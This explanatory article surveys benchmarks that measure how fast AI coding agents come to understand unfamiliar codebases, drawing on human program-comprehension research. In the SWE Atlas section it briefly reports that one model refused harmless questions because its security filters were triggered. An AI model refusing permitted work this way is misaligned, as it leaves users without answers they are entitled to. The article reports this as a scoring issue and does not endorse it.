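# Benchmarks for how quickly AI agents understand unfamiliar codebases, documents and environments

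## What does it mean for an agent to understand an unfamiliar structure quickly?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file search or a command line, sees the result and decides what to do next. People ask agents to fix bugs, add features or draw conclusions from many technical papers, and the agent often has to work within a structure it hasn't seen before. This may be a codebase (the full set of files behind a piece of software), a body of documents, or an environment with unstated rules. All of these have connected parts, so a fact in one place can change the meaning of a fact elsewhere.

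How well an agent handles an unfamiliar structure depends on its harness and context window as well as its language model. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. This limit covers both what the agent has read and the record of what it has done, so more of one leaves less room for the other.

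Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. The standard coding benchmarks give the agent a real bug report and check whether its fix passes the project's tests. A pass shows that the fix works, but *ContextBench* (2026) points out that high pass rates can come from trial and error as well as understanding. It is one of a newer group of benchmarks designed to measure comprehension more directly. Comprehension here means having a working model of the structure good enough to answer new questions about it, predict its behaviour or change it correctly.

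### Four abilities in one task

In an invented but ordinary case, a company's payment system retries failed card charges every hour. The company wants it to wait longer after each failure and give up after the fourth. An agent receives this request and a codebase of 500 files it has never seen. Perhaps six of them matter: the function that retries a charge, the scheduler that runs it, a settings file, a handler for messages from the bank, the code that emails the customer, and a module that labels each charge so the bank can refuse duplicates.

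The agent has to choose what to look at, turn its observations into a map of the whole, keep that map intact over many steps, and use it. Sapunov (2026) makes similar distinctions in *Theory of Code Space*. His agents explored generated codebases of about 30 files with a budget of 20 actions. After every third action, they had to write down which files they thought depended on which.

An agent can fail solely because it chooses the wrong files to read. Suppose it searches for the word "retry" and most of the hits are in networking code, which repeats a request when a connection drops. The agent could read a dozen of those files carefully, work out how they fit together, remember them all, and make a clean edit to the wrong system. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests only this stage, so it defines a relevant file as one the agent needs to read next, whether or not its text resembles the request.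 Sapunov estimated how much poor choices lower scores by having a program that knew the true structure select the files. The score for the map rose from 0.68 to 0.74 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 0.47 to 0.64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 is perfect. Some of that gain may come from the number of files, since the program supplied twenty and the agents opened about fifteen on their own.

Even if the agent opens all six of the right files, it may miss how they connect. The settings file stores the name of the charge-repeating function as text, and the scheduler looks the function up while the program runs, so no import statement links the scheduler to the function. An agent that misses this link may describe each file accurately but can't explain how a failed charge moves through them. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure by rewriting real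 codebases to spread the relevant information over more files without changing how the programs behaved. Agents opened nearly three times as many files but solved fewer of the issues. In one follow-up task, where the agent had to restore a missing link in a chain of imports, GPT-5 succeeded 11% of the time alone and 82% of the time with a short written summary of the structure. The summary also explained how the researchers had altered the code, which is more help than careful reading could have given, so the improvement probably overstates how much of the difficulty lies in working out how the files connect.

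Keeping the map is separate from building it, and gets harder as the work gets longer. At step 6, the agent may notice that the label used to refuse duplicate charges must stay the same across all attempts at one charge. By step 60, its harness may have shortened the early history to save room in the context window (called compaction) and lost this detail. The agent then writes code that makes a new label for every attempt, and some customers pay twice. In Sapunov's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro built a reasonable map by its ninth action and then lost 12 correct links between one report and the next, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost any. Sapunov ran each model only once per codebase. He also suspects that the loss may come from writing each report as a fresh summary instead of updating the last one, in which case the agent may have known more than it reported.

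An agent can understand a structure and still fail to apply what it knows. For example, it can know how failed charges move through the system and still write a retry schedule that gives up after the third failure instead of the fourth. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) looked at coding tasks that agents had narrowly failed and found no case where one more fact about the codebase would clearly have helped. One task called for code that renews a login token ahead of time, but the agent wrote code that tries again after a failure. In another, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly.

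When an agent fails, it can be hard to tell which ability it lacked. *ContextBench* required agents to declare which code they considered essential before they submitted a fix, and compared this with the code they had read. All four language models it tested left out some relevant code they had read. The comparison cannot show whether an agent forgot the code or remembered it but missed its importance. Studies of people face the same problem. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) had 64 participants think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, because moves alone are ambiguous. A player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or clinging to a wrong belief. From the speech, the researchers could distinguish false beliefs about the game, failed plans and slips of the hand. Similarly, a list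 of actions alone will not show why an agent opened the scheduler file for the third time.

### What "quickly" can be counted in

Speed can be measured in actions, files opened, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, and that their makers usually charge for), money or clock time. Agents can easily rank differently depending on the measure. For example, an agent that prints the whole billing directory in one action takes fewer actions than one that reads forty short excerpts, but it may use far more tokens.

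*ContextBench* reports figures for four models in the same simple harness. All four models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the figures are now useful for showing how the columns conflict.

| Model | Rounds of reading per task | Lines read per round | Cost per task | How early it reached relevant code (higher is earlier) | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
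| GPT-5 | 5.87 | 119.29 | $0.45 | 0.591 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.38 | 29.74 | $0.76 | 0.658 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.57 | 26.29 | $0.38 | 0.529 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 22.16 | 11.98 | $0.91 | 0.616 | 40.2% |

GPT-5 is the fastest model when measured by rounds of reading but the slowest when measured by lines read. It read roughly 700 lines per task, against about 200 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on multiplying average rounds per task by average lines per round. Gemini cost the least and solved the fewest issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the relevant code earliest, although it took more than twice as many rounds as GPT-5. Devstral 2 read few lines but cost the most, because each extra round makes the model write more output, and output tokens are expensive.

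The company waiting for its new retry schedule would notice clock time first. But clock time is the hardest unit to interpret, because it depends on factors other than comprehension, such as how fast the servers run the model, how long the project's tests take and whether the harness can run several searches at once. Action counts seem easier to compare, but only if an action gives every agent the same amount of information. Sapunov therefore fixed what each tool returns. A search gave only file names and line numbers, so an agent could not use searches to read the code itself. File counts need similar care. *Agent Retrieval Bench* reports that one agent read 3.2 files per task and that another, Codex CLI, produced about 6 "file/path events", which may not be the same thing.

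Another option is to count the steps an agent takes to reach a relevant file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) counted the steps before an agent first touched any file that the human developers had changed in the real fix. It used this count to test whether a written overview of the codebase helps agents find relevant files sooner, and found that it did not. The measure is objective and easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether the agent understands the file. An agent can reach the right file in two steps by matching a word in the request, without knowing what the file does.

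Low numbers, then, are not good in themselves. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that opening more files did not bring a proportionally higher pass rate, and that past some point it was a sign of struggle. This could be because hard problems make agents read more. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) supports that explanation, since it found that whether longer runs go with success or failure depends on whether one holds the agent or the task's difficulty constant. Agents that gathered context before editing consistently did better than agents that started patching at once. An agent that changes the retry function at its second step looks very fast, but it may have saved time by skipping the work of understanding the code, which the benchmark is supposed to measure.

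Speed is only meaningful relative to a level of comprehension. One can count the actions an agent needs to reach a given level, or plot its score against the number of actions taken and measure the area under the curve, which is larger if the agent understands more sooner. Sapunov measured the area. GPT-5.3-Codex finished with a slightly better map than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.676 against 0.664), but Claude had the larger area (0.350 against 0.306) because it was ahead earlier. With three codebases, the difference in final scores is well within the noise, but the difference in area is larger than the spread between codebases.

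### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists and software researchers studied how people come to understand code long before anyone tested language models on it. The question matters commercially because professional developers spend about 58% of their working time on comprehension, according to recordings of 78 developers over 3,148 hours on seven projects. That figure includes time spent in web browsers and documents as well as in programming tools, and it was lower for senior developers than for junior ones.

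Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, asked what kind of knowledge programmers gain from reading a program. A program contains several kinds of relation. In the payment system, control flow is the order in which steps run after a charge fails. Data flow is what happens to a value, such as the count of attempts. Function is what the code is for, and state is which conditions set off which actions. Pennington gave 80 professional programmers short programs to study, then had them answer questions from memory. They got 21% of the control-flow questions wrong, 28% on data flow, 30% on state and 34% on function.

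Forty of the same programmers then spent 45 minutes studying a 200-line program from a working business and up to 30 minutes modifying it. After the study period they still knew the order of events (control flow) best. After the modification the pattern had reversed, with fewer errors on function and data flow and more on control flow. Extra time might explain some of this, but the shift was stronger among programmers who had to think aloud, which Pennington took as a sign that the task itself was responsible. So people seem to learn the steps code carries out before they learn its purpose, and to learn much of its purpose by changing it. If agents learn similarly, questions asked before an agent changes anything will measure a different kind of comprehension from questions asked afterwards. After the 45 minutes of study, the stronger half of these professionals still got about 40% of the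 questions wrong, adjusted for lucky guesses.

von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, compared six theories of the process. They describe the programmer's mental model as an internal working representation of the software, which may be incomplete. Some theories had programmers start from a guess about the program's purpose and look for code to confirm it; others, Pennington's among them, had them build upwards from the lines. Von Mayrhauser and Vans argued that people switch. Someone reading the payment code line by line might notice a delay that doubles, guess that this is the retry schedule, jump to looking for the other parts such a schedule ought to have, and drop back to reading line by line on meeting something strange. They also noted that most theories assumed a programmer who wants to understand all of the code, whereas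 many real jobs call for only part of it. Our agent does not need all 500 files.

They complained in their survey that nearly all the evidence came from small programs. Only one of the experiments they tabulated used more than 40,000 lines of code. In *A multi-level code comprehension model for large scale software*, Vans partly filled this gap by observing 11 maintenance engineers working on large production systems. That is a small sample, and the human research does not settle how comprehension grows in a codebase of realistic size.

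The emphasis on speed comes from a different source, François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much experience it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the test. If two systems have similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training.

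Chollet makes this precise by splitting the encounter into two phases. During training, the system repeatedly responds to a situation, receives a score and some feedback, and updates itself. It then produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it can do at that task. The evaluation phase runs this program on new situations without the system that produced it, and skill is the average result over all possible evaluations. A codebase test can work in much the same way. The tester lets the agent explore the payment system for twenty actions, stops it, and checks whether new questions can be answered from whatever map it has produced.

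Prior knowledge makes the definition hard to apply to language models. If an agent's model read a popular open-source payment library during training, the agent will find its way around a copy of that library in a few steps, which will look like fast learning. Chollet's remedy is to build tests only on knowledge that humans are born with, such as the persistence of objects or a sense of small numbers. No codebase can meet that condition, because reading code requires knowing a programming language and many conventions. The designer of a codebase benchmark can ensure that the agent has not seen a particular system before, but cannot ensure that it has not seen similar ones.

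Chollet presents his definition of intelligence as one that people can build tests on, not as the "one true" definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests in this tradition may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The same objection applies to code. An agent that understands a Python web service in twenty actions may be slow to understand a set of clinical papers, and a benchmark made entirely of Python web services would not show this.

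## What do long tasks measure that short, localised tests do not?

The first widely used coding tests for language models were very small. In HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, the model reads a description of one Python function and writes the function. This is a localised test, meaning a short task whose relevant information is in the prompt or in one small place. A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another and typically takes a skilled person hours or days. Understanding a large structure ought to matter more in long tasks, and researchers have published several benchmarks of such tasks since late 2025.

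### From one function to a whole program

The best-known step up from single functions was SWE-bench (2023), a bug-fixing benchmark of the kind described earlier. Its tasks are real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source Python projects, and the agent gets the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that people screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The codebases are large, but the changes are small. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical reference solution at about 33 lines, and *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) found that most solutions touch a single file. In the payment system from the previous section, a comparable issue would be that customers get two emails after each failed charge. An agent could find and fix the email code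 without learning how the scheduler finds the retry function.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) makes the tasks larger by replacing the single issue with the release notes for a project's next version, and the agent has to make all the changes in them. There are 48 tasks from seven Python projects, and the original developers changed an average of 610 lines in 21 files per task. GPT-5 solved 21% of the tasks, against 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's headline figure for the best model is 25%, from GPT-5.4, but its results also include GLM-4.7 at 39.6% in one harness and 4.2% in another. With 48 tasks, a score of 25% has a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 39%, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

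RoadmapBench also uses version upgrades. Its 115 upgrades come from 17 projects in five programming languages, and the median upgrade changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files. Each task has several parts, usually five, that are tested separately, so an agent can earn partial credit. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.1% of the tasks and earned 69% of the available credit.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *LongCLI-Bench* from 958 university programming assignments and 50 real workflows. They ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on the assignments, dropped those that it handled easily or that were hard to grade consistently, and ended up with 20 tasks. An expert needs more than 1,000 minutes for the average task. No agent passed more than 16.7% of the tasks. The low scores partly reflect the selection, because tasks chosen for being hard for one agent will usually be hard for similar agents.

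Two other benchmarks have the agent write a whole program without any existing code to read. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), it gets an empty folder and a document of about 18,800 tokens that describes a Python library. The score is the share of the original library's tests that the new version passes. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the agent can run the original program any number of times and read its documentation and some example tests, but cannot see the source code. Its copy must produce exactly the original's output on every test, including tests the agent never sees. One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks.

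| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical size | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 issues | 33 lines changed, mostly in one file | 96.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SWE-EVO | 48 version upgrades | 610 lines changed in 21 files | 39.6% (GLM-4.7) |
| RoadmapBench | 115 version upgrades | 3,700 lines changed in 51 files | 39.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| LongCLI-Bench | 20 mixed projects | projects of 15,000 lines in 104 files | 16.7% (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) |
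| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 libraries | 3,000 lines written | 75.3% (Claude Opus 5) |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | 16,000 lines in the case of gotree | 56% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The scores in the last column are on different scales, because NL2Repo-Bench averages the share of tests passed, while the others count a task only if every test passes. The scores also differ in age. The SWE-bench and NL2Repo-Bench figures come from *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), published in November, and the MirrorCode figure comes from The Decoder's report on the benchmark's launch, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The models behind the four lower scores all have stronger successors, so those scores are probably out of date. The best result on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 40% to 75% in eleven months. MirrorCode's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), estimate that the leading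 models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

The November results also show that long tasks can separate models that short ones cannot. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score 96.0% and 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but 75.3% and 56.8% on NL2Repo-Bench. Training can also raise the two scores by different amounts. *From Repositories to Training Environments* trained a small model to rebuild whole projects from written specifications. The model gained 22.6 points on NL2Repo-Bench, which put it level with GPT-5.5, but only 6.4 on SWE-bench Verified, where it stayed ten points behind. Long tasks therefore measure something extra, which could be comprehension but could also be persistence, planning or a lower rate of careless mistakes.

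### Failing without misunderstanding

Suppose an agent understands the payment system perfectly, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is 0.99ⁿ. This is 90% for 10 steps and 13% for 200. The agent would fail far more often on long tasks than on short ones, even though it understands the system perfectly in both.

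A large drop from short to long tasks is weak evidence of a comprehension problem. GPT-5 solves 65% of single issues. If a version upgrade consisted of four independent issues of the same difficulty, GPT-5 would complete 18% of such upgrades (0.65⁴), which is close to its 21% on SWE-EVO. Many SWE-EVO upgrades contain more than four changes. The tasks that no model solved had about 15 linked pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) on average, and the easiest group had fewer than two. Some pull requests are trivial, so four is only an illustration, but the drop is no larger than one would expect from bundling short tasks.

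*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on code the agents had written themselves. Each agent built a small web server from a specification and then received up to 100 requests to change it. Although the instructions contained everything needed to pass the tests, all seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) failed within about six requests on average when they got no feedback from the tests. The best combination of model and harness got through an average of 6.2 requests. If its chance of success was the same each time, it handled about 86% of requests correctly. Each request bundled five changes, so it got about 97% of individual changes right, and someone watching it make one change at a time would have thought it was doing well.

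The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes. No agent could work for 14 hours on gotree if every mistake were permanent. An agent's chance of success depends on the rate of errors it fails to catch. If it errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, its chance of getting through 200 steps rises from 13% to 82%. Sobal and colleagues found that some agents lasted up to 12 times as many requests when they could see the test results and try again.

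Careless mistakes are hard to separate completely from poor understanding, because understanding can help an agent catch its mistakes. For example, an agent that accidentally gives every attempt at a charge a new label will notice the problem if it knows what the label is for. Otherwise, it relies on someone having written a test that catches the mistake.

Many runs of a long task can fail early even if the risk of getting stuck is the same throughout, so early failure alone doesn't show that the agent never understood the project. Feng and colleagues scored each run by the share of the requirements it met. They say that most runs stalled below 30%, with the share of such runs ranging from 38% to 65% depending on the agent, and take this as evidence of trouble at the very start. With Claude Opus 4.6, 20% of runs met all the new requirements. If the risk of getting stuck were constant, 0.2^0.3,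 or 62%, of runs would get through the first 30% of the task, and the other 38% would stall before that point. The observed share was 38.3%. For the five other commercial agents, the observed share was also within about six points of the prediction. The three open-weight models stalled early 13 to 18 points more often than predicted, so they may have had a real problem with getting started. The calculation assumes that each requirement depends on the one before it, which is only roughly true.

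Failures on RoadmapBench cluster, so an agent tends to get either all of an upgrade right or several parts of it wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 69% of the partial credit. If each task had five independent parts, it would have completed about 16% of tasks, but it completed 39%. GPT-5.4 would have completed about 3% but completed 30%. Failures would cluster this way if agents understood some codebases and not others, but also if some upgrades were easier or if a single error that stopped the program from building made several parts fail at once.

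Some failures have nothing to do with comprehension or carelessness. On *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 scored only 21.7%, mostly because it kept stopping to ask whether it should go on, and nobody was there to answer. In 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished. Limits on steps, time or tokens can also cause such failures. An agent that runs out of time halfway through a version upgrade scores zero, as does one that misunderstood the whole project. Le and colleagues capped agents at about 100 steps per task and Xu and colleagues at two hours, while Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

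### Telling the two explanations apart

The most direct experiment is to give the agent the knowledge it might be missing and see how often it still fails. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, an earlier study described by Sobal and colleagues, gave language models both the plan and the necessary knowledge, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task got longer, apparently because the models were influenced by their own earlier mistakes. Length can therefore cause failures even when there is nothing left to find out, and the 99% in the calculation above may not stay at 99%.

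Feng and colleagues tried something similar with real programming tasks, giving agents a plan of the main steps without code. The pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 15.0% to 41.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These gains suggest that the agents could do most of the individual steps. But a good plan for the payment system would give the agent both advice about the order of work (change the scheduler before the emails) and a fact about the structure (the scheduler and the emails are connected). The experiment cannot show which kind of help mattered.

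In another condition, the agents got no plan but could see which tests had failed and try again, for three rounds in total. This raised the pass rates almost as much, to 55.0% and 40.0%. With only 20 tasks, the difference between the two conditions is less than one task. Test results would help an agent that had made a careless mistake, but also one that had misunderstood the code and learned from the error messages. To tell these cases apart, researchers could give one group of agents only facts about the structure and another group only the order of work. The written summary that Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 in *RepoMirage* is close to the first kind of help.

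Another approach is to run the same agent on the same task several times. Careless mistakes should fall in different places on different runs, whereas a false belief about the code should produce the same mistake repeatedly. Feng and colleagues ran every agent three times per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 10% of runs and passed 10% of tasks at least once, so it must have passed the same two tasks all three times and failed the other 18 every time. If every run had an independent 10% chance of passing, it would have passed about 27% of tasks at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 25% of tasks at least once, compared with an expected 42%. This is some evidence against pure bad luck, but a careless agent would also fail the longest tasks every time. Distinguishing carelessness from a false belief would require checking whether the agent made the same mistake in each run, and the published scores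 do not include this.

Researchers can also sort failures by what went wrong. Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 3,603 failed parts of RoadmapBench tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, 58% of the failures were code that built correctly but behaved wrongly, mostly because of ordinary defects, misread requirements or incorrectly connected components. For the weakest model, Seed-2.0-Pro, the main problems were code that did not build and missing features. Incorrect connections look most like a failure to understand the structure, but they can also result from inattention. Le and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for a similar analysis and attributed more than 60% of GPT-5's failures on SWE-EVO to not following the release notes properly. That would be a failure to understand the request rather than the code. Le and colleagues did not check the labels against human judgement.

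Benchmarks also need to vary task length and structural complexity separately. On RoadmapBench, as the number of changed files rises, success falls from 48% to 19% for Claude and from 43% to 8% for Gemini. This may be because agents have to understand more of the codebase at once, or because upgrades that touch more files also involve more lines of code and so more chances to make a mistake. A cleaner comparison would hold the amount of work fixed and spread it over more files. Another option is to ask the agent questions about the code instead of having it make changes, as SWE Atlas does.

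### Passing without understanding

A passing score is easier to interpret if the tests are thorough. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and helped build MirrorCode, checked how reliable the tests in SWE-bench Verified are. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. They either accepted each one or requested changes and gave the main reason.

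Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

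Not all of these rejections count against the agent's understanding. Some maintainers objected to poor style or to code that ignored the project's conventions. A newcomer has to learn those conventions, but an agent could break them while knowing exactly how the program works. Rejections for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code are stronger evidence of misunderstanding. For example, an agent whose fix for the duplicate emails also blocks the bank's messages has missed a connection between the two, even if no test covers it.

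METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and quality had improved between some of the earlier models. The reference fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so the study is about small changes. A change of thousands of lines has more places where it can be wrong and still pass the tests.

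The closest comparison for newer models is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Open-source maintainers wrote criteria for what they would merge, and a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Slightly older models from the same two companies score 96% on SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode 2.0 has harder tasks as well as stricter grading, so the difference does not measure how many solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified a maintainer would reject.

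Passing MirrorCode is stronger evidence of understanding, at least of what a program does. On average, 34% of its tests are hidden, and the agent's version must match the original exactly on inputs the agent has never tried. A table of memorised outputs would fail, so the agent needs something that predicts the program's behaviour in new cases, which is one of the things comprehension means here. However, Epoch AI cannot rule out that agents also remember some of the original source code from training. The standard is also so strict that an agent can understand much of a program and still fail. For example, the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and count as failures under the benchmark's rule.

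### The same label can mean different work

Even if one could interpret passes and failures perfectly, it would still matter what the tasks required the agent to understand. In September 2026, Shayanfar and colleagues compared 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks consist mainly of bug fixes and three of new features. They described each reference solution in three ways:

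- **Spread** is how widely the change is distributed over the project's files and folders.
- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines together. A change that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces code line for line scores 0.5.
- **Centrality** combines how many other parts of the project depend on the affected code, how many it depends on, how often developers have recently changed it, and how complex it is.

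Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three, including pairs with the same label. The two bug-fixing benchmarks differed on all three.

The differences between the feature benchmarks come largely from how they were built. FeatBench contains only changes to existing functions and gives no hints about the implementation. FeatureBench removes code from a working project, and the agent has to restore it, usually with the names and inputs of the missing functions still in place. FEA-Bench has the agent add new components and supplies their names and descriptions. In the payment system, a FeatBench task might be to change the retry schedule, so the agent would have to work out what else relies on it. A FeatureBench task might be to fill in an empty function called "calculate_next_retry", whose name and inputs reveal part of the design.

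Shayanfar and colleagues also ran six agents on all the tasks. Every agent tended to succeed more often on changes that were less spread out and affected less central code, although the associations were only weak to moderate. Runs failed more often when a change mixed additions with deletions, as changes to existing behaviour often do. These results fit the idea that connected code is harder to change because the agent has to understand more of it. They are only correlations, though, and the benchmarks also differ in their projects, hints and task selection.

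A long task can require less understanding of a system's structure than a short one. An agent might write 3,000 lines for a new reporting tool that nothing else in the company uses, and then change three lines in the module that labels each charge. The second job is smaller but depends on more of the system. *From Repositories to Training Environments* measures size and connectedness separately. It defines connectedness as the share of all ordered pairs of functions in which the first function can reach the second through a chain of calls. The researchers revised their training tasks to raise both measures, and a model trained on the revised tasks scored 5.1 points higher on NL2Repo-Bench than one trained on the originals. Because they raised both together and also repaired faulty tasks, it's unclear how much of the gain came from connectedness.

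## Can understanding of a codebase be tested by asking questions about it?

A new employee at the company with the payment system might ask, "If the bank's reply gets lost, could we charge someone twice?" A good answer would be that the scheduler retries the charge with the same label on every attempt, and the bank refuses a second charge with that label. Several benchmarks consist of questions like this. The agent receives a codebase and a question, explores the code, and writes an answer without changing anything. It therefore can't fail because of an editing mistake or pass because the project's tests are incomplete.

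Answers are harder to grade than coding tasks, because two correct answers may share hardly any words. A common solution is a rubric, a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. One criterion for the question above might be "explains that the label stays the same across attempts". A second language model, called the judge, checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

### Questions that require running the program

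Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built one of the hardest benchmarks of this type. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. In 124 of them, the agent answers questions about a codebase. In the others, it writes tests or refactors code (reorganises it without changing what it does).

For Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *SWE Atlas*, professional engineers got to know each project before writing deliberately vague questions about it. Of these questions, 35% are about how a system's parts fit together, 30% are about the cause of some puzzling behaviour, and 23% are about things a new engineer would want to know. The rest concern security or the use of a library. The agent can build and run the software and write temporary scripts, but it fails the task if it leaves any change in the source code.

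One task asks why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes delivers replies to the wrong user. Reading the code is enough to find the cause. Each contact in the database has a reply address, nothing stops two contacts from having the same one, and the program uses whichever matching contact it finds first. A full answer also requires running the program to trace several replies to one address that end up with different users, and to show what happens to a reply that matches no contact.

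GPT-5.4 started a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and recorded where each one went. After it deleted one of the contacts, a reply reached a different user. But GPT-5.4 never tried an address that matched nothing, so it missed a required criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause but sent only one reply, and met 67% of the criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met 33%. The benchmark counts a question as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, so all three agents failed.

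A March 2026 experiment, reported in an early version of Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, measured how much running the program matters. When agents could only search and view files, the share of questions solved fell from 29% to 18% for a version of GPT-5.2 and to 16% for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents still solved more than half as many questions as before, although the benchmark's designers say that exploring the code is not enough. Some of the drop must come from the rubrics, because an agent that can't run anything will miss any criterion that requires output from a live run, however well it understands the code.

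In the May 2026 results, GPT-5.4 solved 40.8% of the questions using OpenAI's harness, Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 40.3% using Anthropic's, Claude Code. Each agent tried every task three times. Over the whole suite of 284 tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of attempts and Opus 4.7 passed 41.9%, but each passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues interpret this as a lack of consistency. But the agents were much more consistent than if every attempt had an independent 43.5% chance of success, in which case they would pass all three on only 8% of tasks. The agents could do some tasks reliably and could not do others, with a modest number in between.

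Scores have risen quickly since then. Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5 at 63.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 59.1%, each with a margin of error of about five points, so their order is uncertain. Refusals distort some scores. Claude Fable 5 got 39%, well below the older Opus 4.8 at 57%, after some harmless questions triggered its security filters. Scale Labs counts these refusals as failures because a real user would get no answer either.

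Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, another Scale Labs benchmark, which consists of longer coding tasks. Questions can evidently still distinguish between agents when coding tasks no longer can. The two benchmarks differ in strictness as well as in what they test, so the gap between the scores doesn't mean that Opus 5 fails to understand a third of the code it edits successfully.

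### What a rubric rewards

A question in SWE Atlas has 10.5 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to count as solving it. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 92% of the time would solve about 42% of the questions, and one that met each 96% of the time would solve about 65%. On that assumption, the whole improvement since May could come from agents meeting four more criteria in every hundred. The criteria are not independent, because an agent that misses the main idea will fail several at once. Still, the solve rate alone doesn't measure how close the failed answers came to passing.

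*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for answers that a strict all-or-nothing rule would count as failures. Its 500 questions come from GitHub Discussions, the forums attached to software projects on GitHub. The 50 projects it covers started in 2024 or later and have about 1,200 files on average. A language model turned each answer that the asker or a maintainer had accepted into a checklist of one to four facts, worth nine points in total, and a tenth point is for clarity. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 62.1% of the points but got full marks on only 27.5% of the questions. GPT-5.2 earned slightly more points (62.7%) but slightly fewer full marks (26.0%), so the ranking of the two models depends on the scoring rule.

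A good argument for strict grading is that, in a connected system, one missing fact can make the rest of an answer useless or dangerous. Someone who learns everything about the retry schedule except that the label must stay the same may write code that charges customers twice. But this justifies an all-or-nothing rule only if every criterion is that important.

Some criteria in SWE Atlas require information that the question doesn't directly ask for. One question is about how alerts in Grafana, a monitoring tool, behave under stress. It covers what the system works on first, what happens to a check that someone cancels halfway, whether results arrive in order, and how all this differs under normal load. It doesn't mention retries, but one of its 11 required criteria is that the answer reports how the system retries a failed check. An agent could explain the scheduling perfectly and still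 fail because it left out the retries.

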